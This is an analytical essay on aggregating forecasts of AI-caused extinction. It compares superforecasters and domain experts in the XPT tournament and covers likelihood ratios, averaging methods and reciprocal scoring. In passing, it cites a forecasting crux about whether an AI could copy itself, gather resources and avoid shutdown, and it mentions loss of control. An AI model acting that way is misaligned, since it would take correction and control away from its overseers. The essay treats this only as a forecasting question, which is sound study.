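The benchmark results bear mainly on the chance that advanced AI arrives in time. If superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of progress, the judge could correct their estimate of that chance and leave their estimate of the chance of extinction given advanced AI unchanged.

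The XPT asked when an AI system would meet four conditions. It had to pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the superforecasters' median date for this "advanced AI" was 2060, so they gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2100. Since no probability can exceed 100%, correcting their forecast of its arrival could at most double their 0.38% forecast of AI-caused extinction by 2100, to 0.76%.

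The real limit is probably tighter. The superforecasters' 95th percentile was 2120, and a smooth curve through their answers implies a chance of about 87% by 2100. Raising that chance to 100% would increase the 0.38% figure only to 0.44% (own calculation).

Other definitions give very different results. FRI's follow-up survey asked about AGI, defined as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or an equally profound transformation. It also asked about transformative AI, defined as world output in some year exceeding its previous peak by more than 15%. The superforecasters' median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%. If their entire 0.38% estimate of extinction risk depended on that event, treating the event as certain would raise the estimate to about 10%.

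The table repeats this calculation for each definition. The last column shows how much of the log difference between 0.38% and 3% would be explained by the groups' disagreement about the event.

| Event | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Superforecasters' extinction estimate if the event were certain (own calculation) | Share of the disagreement explained (own calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
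| Advanced AI by 2100 | about 87% | 95% | 0.44% | 4% |
| Bostrom affirms AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% | 0.51% | 7% |
| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% | 2.9% | 21% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.75% | 15% | 10% | 67% |

So disagreement about the arrival of AI could explain almost none of the gap between the groups or two-thirds of it, depending on the definition. The figures in the last two rows are probably too high, since AI that arrived between 2070 and 2100 could also cause extinction. An AI could even kill everyone before the economy had grown quickly, and then transformative AI, as FRI defined it, would never have occurred.

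The medians also don't fit together well. In the same survey, the superforecasters gave a median chance of 3.75% to transformative AI by 2070 but only 3% to growth above 15% by 2100, which is the same event with 30 more years to happen. Hadshar concludes that the forecasters' views appear inconsistent. However, different numbers of people answered the questions.

Even with perfectly consistent forecasters, dividing one median by another can be misleading. Take three invented forecasters.

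| Forecaster | Chance of advanced AI | Chance of extinction if it arrives | Overall chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Ben | 50% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Carla | 90% | 1% | 0.9% |
| Median | 50% | 1% | 0.9% |

Dividing the median overall chance of extinction by the median chance of advanced AI gives 1.8%, but the actual median for extinction if advanced AI arrives is 1%. A careful analyst would do the division for each person and then take the median.

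Asking people directly avoids this problem. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of AI extinction by 2100 when asked to assume that AGI or transformative AI arrives by 2070. That puts their answer a little above 1.5%, far below the 10% in the table and about half of the domain experts' 3%, although the experts gave their figure without that assumption.

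We can use the direct answer to see what would happen if superforecasters adopted the domain experts' timelines. Take 1.5% as the risk if transformative AI arrives by 2070. To be consistent with an overall 0.38%, the risk if it doesn't must be about 0.34%. Raising the chance of arrival from 3.75% to 15% then gives

0.15 × 1.52% + 0.85 × 0.34% ≈ 0.51%.

The same calculation for AGI, with the chance rising from 13% to 20%, gives 0.47% (own calculations, using exactly four times 0.38%). On these figures, the two groups disagree mostly about what advanced AI would do rather than when it will arrive.

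This holds only if the speed of AI progress doesn't affect how dangerous advanced AI is. Faster progress might leave less time to make AI safe, which would raise the chance of extinction given advanced AI. It could also give people experience with capable systems sooner, which might lower that chance.

A judge also risks double counting. She could raise the superforecasters' 0.38% because AI progressed faster than they expected, and trust them less because they failed to expect it, but making both corrections in full would use the same four results twice. It is more consistent to correct the estimate for any error about speed she can identify, then reduce her trust only to the extent that the miss suggests other faults in their reasoning.

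### What would change the two sides' minds

FRI also asked people who disagreed about AI risk which near-term events would change their minds. In April and May 2023 it brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 domain experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism movement recommended the concerned experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

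The sceptics and the concerned participants forecast the probability of existential catastrophe, which included both extinction and an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned participants' from 25% to 20%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after the release of GPT-4, not because of the sceptics' arguments.

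The participants then looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best questions due by 2030 was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers calculated each participant's estimate after a yes and after a no, then weighted the gap between participants in each case by how likely that answer was. For a typical pair of one sceptic and one concerned participant, the answer would shrink the gap on average from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, a reduction of only about 5%.

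Progress in many AI capabilities and AI's near-term effects on the economy were even weaker cruxes, so benchmark scores are unlikely to settle the extinction debate. The two sides already agreed that powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned participants 88%, that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields.

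The two groups still disagreed about how soon AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned participants' median date was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would develop goals that threatened people, how hard it would be to kill everyone and how well society would respond. Their estimates of the chance of a broader set of terrible outcomes within the next thousand years were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

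The 5% figure measures how much people expect to change their own views after one question, so it isn't an estimate of k, which measures how far an outsider should extend her trust in a group. The figure is also in percentage points, so even a large proportional change by a sceptic barely affects it. A sceptic who went from 0.1% to 1% would raise her estimate tenfold but close only 0.9 points of a 22.7-point gap.

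FRI also chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so more moderate participants might find near-term results more informative. And people can be wrong about what would persuade them. The results still suggest keeping k well below 1, since people who had studied the question for weeks saw little connection between near-term AI progress and the chance of catastrophe.

### Whether a record can validate such forecasts

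The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think the estimates are too unreliable to use in public policy. A forecaster can defend a probability with past frequencies, a theory of how the event comes about, or personal judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay from AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these works for extinction from AI.

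Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. To estimate the risk of human extinction from AI, people have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. There is also no theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroids, whose paths follow known physics.

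That leaves personal judgement, which needs the support of a good forecasting record. But forecasters earn their records on ordinary questions, so those records can't validate their skill at predicting rare and unprecedented events. Tetlock has argued that even events that look unique belong to some wider class. A Greek exit from the euro, for example, would also have been a failed negotiation or a withdrawal from an international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this approach can work in geopolitics but think human extinction caused by AI is far more unusual than geopolitical events.

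Even though each event is rare, a large set of unlikely short-range events could show whose small probabilities are better. As we saw earlier, if one forecaster gives 0.38% and another gives 3% on each of about 41 independent questions, and all resolve no, the likelihood ratio is 3 in favour of the lower forecast. Such a test would still be little help in judging forecasts of an event that differs in kind from all of those in the set. FRI is working on ways to improve low-probability forecasts.

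The best reply comes from the 25-year study, where Tetlock and colleagues point out that giving no weight at all to forecasters' records means being certain that a break with the past has made them worthless. A k of exactly 0 is therefore an extreme assumption too. Suppose a judge is 90% sure that short-range skill is useless for extinction forecasts and 10% sure that it transfers completely. If she began by trusting the two groups equally, the ratio of 3.7 should raise her trust in the domain experts from 50% to about 53%, the same result as a k of about 0.09 (own calculation).

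This reply rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that k is large, and 0.09 is close enough to zero that Narayanan and Kapoor could accept it with little change to their position. Their main objection is to governments imposing burdens on people, for instance by restricting open AI models, based on numbers that nobody can justify to those who disagree. They don't object to forecasting AI extinction as an academic exercise, and Narayanan advises FRI's expert panel. Someone judging privately can reasonably act on weak evidence that a government shouldn't use as its public justification.

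### Why reciprocal scoring does not test truth

FRI tried to make up for the missing feedback with reciprocal scoring, which rewarded participants for predicting other people's forecasts of distant events. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) recommends dividing skilled forecasters into two separate teams. Each person predicts the other team's median answer and wins more money the closer she gets. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, if everyone expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to agree on.

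But forecasters who are rewarded for matching each other can also agree on answers that took little or no work. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who estimate deaths from pandemics over the next century. Each would answer 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious work. If they win the prize only when all three answers match, they could settle on any of these numbers, because nobody gains by changing her answer alone. Karger and colleagues solve this problem by assuming that at least one forecaster always does the serious work, that the others know this, and that everyone who does the work expects the rest to reach the same answer.

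Hard work still doesn't guarantee the truth. In the researchers' mathematical model, each forecaster receives a private signal that equals the true value plus some random error, so the average of many signals is correct. Suppose we add an error b that everybody shares. Forecaster i's signal becomes

signal(i) = truth + b + error(i).

If people report their signals, the average answer is truth + b. The distance between forecaster i and that average is error(i), because b cancels. Everyone can therefore get an excellent score while being wrong by b, however large b is. If both teams said 0.38% and the right figure was 10%, they would all still score well for agreeing.

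In June 2021 the researchers tested the method by asking 1,284 people online to forecast ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, for the end of that month. One group could win money for accuracy, a second, the reciprocal group, for predicting the answers of a panel of superforecasters, and a third only by chance. On the main measure, the reciprocal group was as accurate as the accuracy group, and both were more accurate than the third group. On a second measure, which used people's full ranges, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the accuracy group.

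The experiment shows that reciprocal scoring makes people work about as hard as ordinary scoring does. But the experiment covered outcomes less than four weeks away, for which anyone could look up recent figures, so a panel of good forecasters was unlikely to share a large error. A shared error of that size is much more plausible in forecasts of extinction by 2100, and the scoring would not reveal it.

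In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock recommend reciprocal scoring to supplement ordinary accuracy scores. They argue that it could save many lives even if it improved forecasts only one to five years ahead. That claim is more modest and more plausible than the claim that reciprocal scoring makes forecasts for 2100 accurate.

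## Revising the weight given to each extinction estimate

A judge who has chosen a likelihood ratio and a transfer fraction still has two estimates of extinction risk, 0.38% and 3%, and usually wants one. To combine them, she has to choose an averaging method and a weight for each group. She may also decide to withhold some weight from both groups.

### Two ways to average

Linear averaging multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. With equal weights,

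0.5 × 0.38% + 0.5 × 3% = 1.69%.

The main alternative is to average the log odds. A probability of 0.38% is odds of about 1:262, and 3% is about 1:32.3. With equal weights, this is equivalent to multiplying the two odds and taking the square root. Since √(262 × 32.3) ≈ 92, the combined odds are about 1:92, or 1.07% (own calculation).

The linear average depends mostly on the larger estimate. If superforecasters had said 0.0038%, a hundredth of their actual estimate, the linear average would fall only to 1.50%, while the log odds average would fall to 0.11% (own calculations). According to *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, linear averaging is the most common method in fields such as meteorology, economics and medical diagnosis, and it often performs better than more sophisticated methods.

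The suitable method for the XPT depends on why the groups disagree. *Average probabilities, not log odds*, a post on a discussion forum, argues for linear averaging when one source is roughly right, the others add nothing useful, and nobody can tell which source that is. Suppose an insurer must pay £1 million if an event happens, and the true chance is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%. The fair premium is then either £3,800 or £30,000, which average £16,900, the premium that linear averaging gives. An insurer who used the log odds average would charge about £10,700 and lose about £6,200 per policy on average (own calculations).

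Another objection in the post is that when log odds are averaged, the results for separate periods don't sum to the result for the whole period. The XPT's figures show this. If we treat each group's medians as one consistent forecast, superforecasters gave AI extinction a 0.03% chance by 2050 and 0.35% between then and 2100, while domain experts gave it 1.1% and 1.9%. Averaging the log odds gives 0.18% for the earlier period and 0.82% for the later one, a total of 1.00%, but averaging the forecasts for the whole period the same way gives 1.07%. The linear averages are 0.565% and 1.125%, which sum to 1.69%, the linear average for the whole period (own calculations).

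Several commenters disagreed with the post. One had simulated forecasters who watch the same situation develop for different lengths of time. Better-informed forecasters tend to give more extreme answers, and averaging log odds did better because it gives those answers more influence. Commenters also reported that log odds averages and medians beat linear averages on yes-or-no questions at Metaculus. That is good evidence about pooling many individuals' forecasts on ordinary questions. It is less useful for combining two group medians that differ by a factor of eight, because nobody knows whether the superforecasters' lower figure reflects better information.

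Both methods give an answer between the two inputs, but the right answer sometimes lies outside that range. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives the example of two experts who start at 50%, find independent evidence against a claim, and each end at 25%. Someone who learns of both pieces of evidence should go down to 10%. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes a general version of this, which adds up the experts' shifts from a shared prior. Counting every shift in full is exactly right if the experts' evidence is independent given the outcome.

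Applying this to the XPT would give implausible results, because the two groups had much the same public information and spent months arguing with each other, so their evidence overlaps heavily. If everyone had started at 10%, both groups would have found strong reasons to lower their estimates, and the combined figure would be 0.11%. If everyone had started at 0.1%, both would have found reasons to raise them, and the combined figure would be 10.5% (own calculations). An answer between 0.38% and 3% is more sensible.

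### The revised estimates

The table uses linear averages. The first judge starts out trusting the two groups equally, and the second starts out trusting superforecasters four times as much as the other group. The ratio of 65 is calculated as if the four AI results were independent, while the ratio of 3.7 accounts for their common cause. The last row assumes a transfer fraction of 0.2, which reduces the ratio from 3.7 to 3.7^0.2 ≈ 1.3 (own calculations).

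| Likelihood ratio for the domain experts | Experts' weight, from 50:50 | Estimate | Experts' weight, from 80:20 for superforecasters | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no new evidence) | 50% | 1.69% | 20% | 0.90% |
| 65 | 98.5% | 2.96% | 94% | 2.85% |
| 3.7 | 79% | 2.44% | 48% | 1.64% |
| 1.3 (3.7 with k = 0.2) | 57% | 1.86% | 25% | 1.02% |

With the naive ratio, both judges' estimates rise almost to the experts' 3%. After the correction for correlation and the discount for transfer, they rise by only 10% and 13%. The estimates still differ by 0.84 percentage points, about five times as much as the evidence changed either one, because the judges started with different weights.

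The averaging method also changes the estimate more than the discounted evidence does. For a judge with equal weights, switching from linear to log odds averaging lowers the estimate from 1.69% to 1.07%, while applying the ratio of 1.3 raises it by 0.17 percentage points. Anyone who reports an average should therefore say which kind it is.

Moving weight from the superforecasters to the domain experts can't raise the estimate above the experts' 3%, however badly the superforecasters did on the benchmarks. For the judge who began at 1.69%, the estimate can grow by a factor of at most 1.8. Anyone who concludes from the benchmark results that the risk is 10% must have used something besides these two estimates.

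The table also keeps the superforecasters' estimate at 0.38%. The previous section showed that adopting the experts' timelines for transformative AI would raise it to about 0.51%. If a judge starts with equal weights, makes that correction, and then applies the ratio of 1.3 for any other faults in the superforecasters' reasoning, the combined estimate is 1.92% instead of 1.86% (own calculation).

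An analyst can use each group's estimate separately instead of averaging them. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy calls the tournament's forecasts the gold standard for estimating future biological catastrophes, but warns that they are not necessarily correct. He runs his model with each group's figures in turn, which shows whether the disagreement changes the decision. An average would hide this. One of his figures is 140 times the other, so an equal-weights average would be about half the larger figure, and the smaller one would have almost no effect.

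### What a weight means

It is tempting to read the 79% in the table as the probability that the domain experts are right. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022), a review of methods for combining forecasts, describes this reading, in which a source's weight is the probability that its forecast is the true one. The linear average is then ordinary probability theory:

P(extinction) = P(superforecasters right) × 0.38% + P(experts right) × 3%.

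Using Bayes' rule also requires treating the weights as probabilities of rival claims, because those are what the rule revises. If the weights only expressed how much influence a judge wants each group to have, she would have no particular reason to multiply them by a likelihood ratio.

*Combining probability distributions* (2015) instead treats weights as measures of reliability, which an analyst can learn about from new data. *An interpretation of weights in linear opinion pooling* observes that philosophers usually take a weight to express something like trust, without explaining what trust is. It proposes defining the weight through beliefs about how well an expert's opinion tracks the truth, which an analyst could try to measure.

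If the weights are taken literally as each forecaster's "probability of being right", the judge must be certain that the true risk is either 0.38% or 3%, because the weights add up to 1. The judge in the section on absolute accuracy also considered a third forecaster, who had expected much faster progress, and after the four results she gave that forecaster about half of her trust. If the third forecaster's estimate of extinction were 20%, her average would be about 11%, and if it were 0.1%, her average would be about 1.3% (own calculations, with no discount for transfer). She can use benchmark results to decide how much to trust this forecaster on AI progress, but not to work out which of those extinction estimates the forecaster would give.

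Each estimate is also a group median rather than one person's worked-out theory. Suppose 80% of a group think the risk is 0.1% and 20% think it is 10%. The median is 0.1% and the linear average is 2.1%, and "the group is right" doesn't correspond to any single claim about the world. In *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024), Scott Alexander says he knows of at least ten superforecasters who are very concerned about AI. He wonders whether opinion among superforecasters has two separate peaks and, if so, how often taking the median works on questions like that.

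As the earlier sections showed, a weight derived from one kind of question may not hold for another. It is safer to read the weight as a summary of how much better one group's numbers are likely to be on a given kind of question, and the linear formula as an approximation that uses two candidates to represent many.

### Discounting a source and correcting it

People who say that superforecasters' AI misses make their 0.38% extinction estimate less credible may be discounting the source, giving it less weight because it now looks less informative. Or they may be correcting a bias, adjusting the estimate itself to offset the direction in which the source is known to err.

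A reader who discounts a source falls back on whatever she would have believed without it. With a weight w on the source,

estimate = w × source + (1 − w) × own prior.

Suppose one reader's own prior for human extinction from AI by 2100 is 0.02%, because she thinks it would be extremely hard to kill nearly everyone. She gives superforecasters a weight of 80%, which puts her estimate at 0.31%. After the benchmark results, she cuts the weight to 50% and her estimate falls to 0.20%. For a second reader with a prior of 10%, the same cut raises the estimate from 2.3% to 5.2% (own calculations from assumed priors). Trusting superforecasters less therefore moves the two readers' estimates further apart.

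Discounting can lower the estimate even for someone who shifts trust towards the domain experts. Take the reader with the 0.02% prior again, but suppose she began with 40% on each group and 20% on her own view, which gives 1.36%. Both groups missed badly, so she cuts their combined weight from 80% to 50%. She then divides that 50% according to the full ratio of 3.7, leaving 10.6% for superforecasters and 39.4% for the experts:

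0.106 × 0.38% + 0.394 × 3% + 0.5 × 0.02% ≈ 1.23%.

The comparison between the groups pushed her estimate up, but their poor absolute accuracy pushed it down by more.

Doubt about a very small probability can raise a linear average. If a reader thinks the 0.38% is equally likely to be ten times too high, about right or ten times too low, the average of 0.038%, 0.38% and 3.8% is 1.41%. The average rises because a tenfold increase adds more percentage points than a tenfold decrease removes. This increase comes from the assumed spread, not from the benchmark results, so the reader could have made the same adjustment in 2022. It also disappears if she averages log odds.

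Correcting an estimate for bias is a stronger step than changing its weight, because it moves the estimate in a known direction whatever the reader's prior is. Superforecasters gave an average of 9.7% to four AI outcomes that all occurred. Multiplying their odds by 9.3 would have brought that average to 50%. The same factor would raise their extinction forecast from 0.38% to 3.4%, above the domain experts' 3%. The equivalent factor for the experts, 3.1, would raise their forecast to 8.7% (own calculations).

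These corrected figures have no good support. The 50% target is arbitrary, and all four misses came from one burst of progress. More importantly, the correction assumes that forecasters who underestimate benchmark scores also underestimate catastrophes. Their climate forecasts show that they don't underestimate everything new. Faster AI progress by itself raises their extinction figure only to about 0.5%, as we saw.

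A larger correction would require evidence that superforecasters also give too little probability to serious harm. The best evidence would be resolved questions about accidents, misuse or loss of control. The XPT has a question about another kind of disaster that resolves in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that both groups expected about two international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths each by then. Five such emergencies would suggest that both groups underestimate disasters, but this evidence would be about pandemics, not AI, and would hardly distinguish the groups from each other.

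A bias can also inflate extinction estimates. Members of the public gave far lower estimates when FRI asked them for odds instead of percentages. If tournament participants shared that bias, correcting for it would lower both the 0.38% and the 3%.

### What people have argued

The introductory article *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* makes the case against the low estimates. It notes that the XPT figures, especially the superforecasters', are much lower than those of most researchers in the field. It suggests that this may be largely because superforecasters were confident that AI would not transform the world soon, citing the 3.75% chance they gave to transformative AI by 2070. It also points out that XPT participants strongly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU.

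This argument for correcting a bias has the merit of explaining where the bias comes from. But when FRI asked superforecasters to assume that AGI would arrive by 2070, their median extinction estimate rose only to 1%, according to the full tournament report. (The summary cited in the previous section implies a little over 1.5%.) A belief in slow progress therefore explains only part of their low estimate, and most of the gap between them and researchers who give 10% or more must come from something else. Alexander adds that in FRI's later panel of sceptics and concerned experts, the two sides had fairly similar expectations for the next decade, yet the sceptics stayed near 0.1%.

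Others reject the low estimates without relying on the misses. In *Are very low p(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable?*, a participant suspects that superforecasters who give such low figures aren't really answering the question. He dismisses the argument for partly deferring to them, which is that they have beaten supposed experts when something was at stake. If his suspicion is right, their benchmark scores are irrelevant, since a forecaster can be accurate on one question and misread another.

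*Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, a short forum post, takes the opposite view, arguing that everyone should revise their views on AI extinction because Tetlock's research shows superforecasters to be significantly better than domain experts. The evidence comparing the two groups is weaker than this suggests, as we saw in the section on the earlier track record. In a reply, one reader worried about the claim that "the forecasters" think the risk is low, because many excellent forecasters, including the Samotsvety group, give much higher figures. Forecasters with strong records can therefore give very different estimates, but a list of concerned forecasters doesn't show what typical ones believe.

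The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) interprets the tournament more cautiously. Because short-run accuracy was not correlated with estimates of long-run risk, it concludes that this accuracy has so far provided "limited evidence" about whose long-term estimates are most credible. Before the tournament, Karger and colleagues at FRI had already warned that existential risk is a field with slow feedback and few good proxies for long-run outcomes.

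On FRI's reading, the transfer fraction is near zero, so a judge should hardly change her weights. As the previous section explains, the data are compatible with that reading but don't require it. Someone who thinks AI questions are the relevant ones can accept FRI's result and still apply a ratio of 1.3.

In March 2024 Alexander wrote about that later panel, whose sceptics had ended with an estimate of 0.12%. He had already lowered his own estimate after the XPT, and said he would not keep updating on every new study.

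A simple example shows what he was avoiding. Suppose a reader starts at 10% and moves a third of the way towards each new panel's estimate, which is always 0.12%. She is at 6.7% after one panel and 0.29% after ten (own calculation). If the panels contain similar people with similar reasons, she has learned almost nothing from the last nine, yet her final estimate depends on how often someone repeated the study. FRI had also picked the participants because they disagreed, so the sceptics' low figure was no surprise.

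The panel did add some new information, however. A common complaint about the XPT was that its superforecasters hadn't studied AI closely enough. The panel's superforecasters had, and Alexander reports that each side could summarise the other's arguments very well. Anyone who had discounted the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for lack of study should then have reduced that discount. By the same reasoning, benchmark results that a reader has already counted against superforecasters are not a reason to discount their estimates again.

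### Checking someone else's update

Suppose a writer argues that superforecasters gave only 2.3% to an IMO gold medal, so their extinction estimate is worthless and the real risk is at least 10%. The gold medal gives a likelihood ratio of 3.7 for the domain experts, who said 3%. The remaining distance to 10% comes from the writer's own prior or from an assumed bias, and the writer hasn't defended either. Questions like these help to find such gaps:

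- Which resolved questions does the argument rely on, and would the person have chosen them before knowing the answers?
- Does it treat several benchmark results as independent? For the XPT's four, that is the difference between a ratio of 65 and one of about 3.7.
- How much did the person trust each group beforehand, and did they write it down at the time?
- How much of the evidence about short-range AI questions do they carry over to extinction? Someone who doesn't mention this has probably carried over all of it.
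- Does the new estimate lie between the original ones? If it doesn't, what moved it outside?
- If they now trust a source less, what estimate are they falling back on, and where did it come from?
- If they are correcting a bias, what shows that the bias also affects forecasts of catastrophes?
- Have they already counted the same results, or an earlier panel of similar people?
- Would slow AI progress have moved them at least slightly in the other direction?
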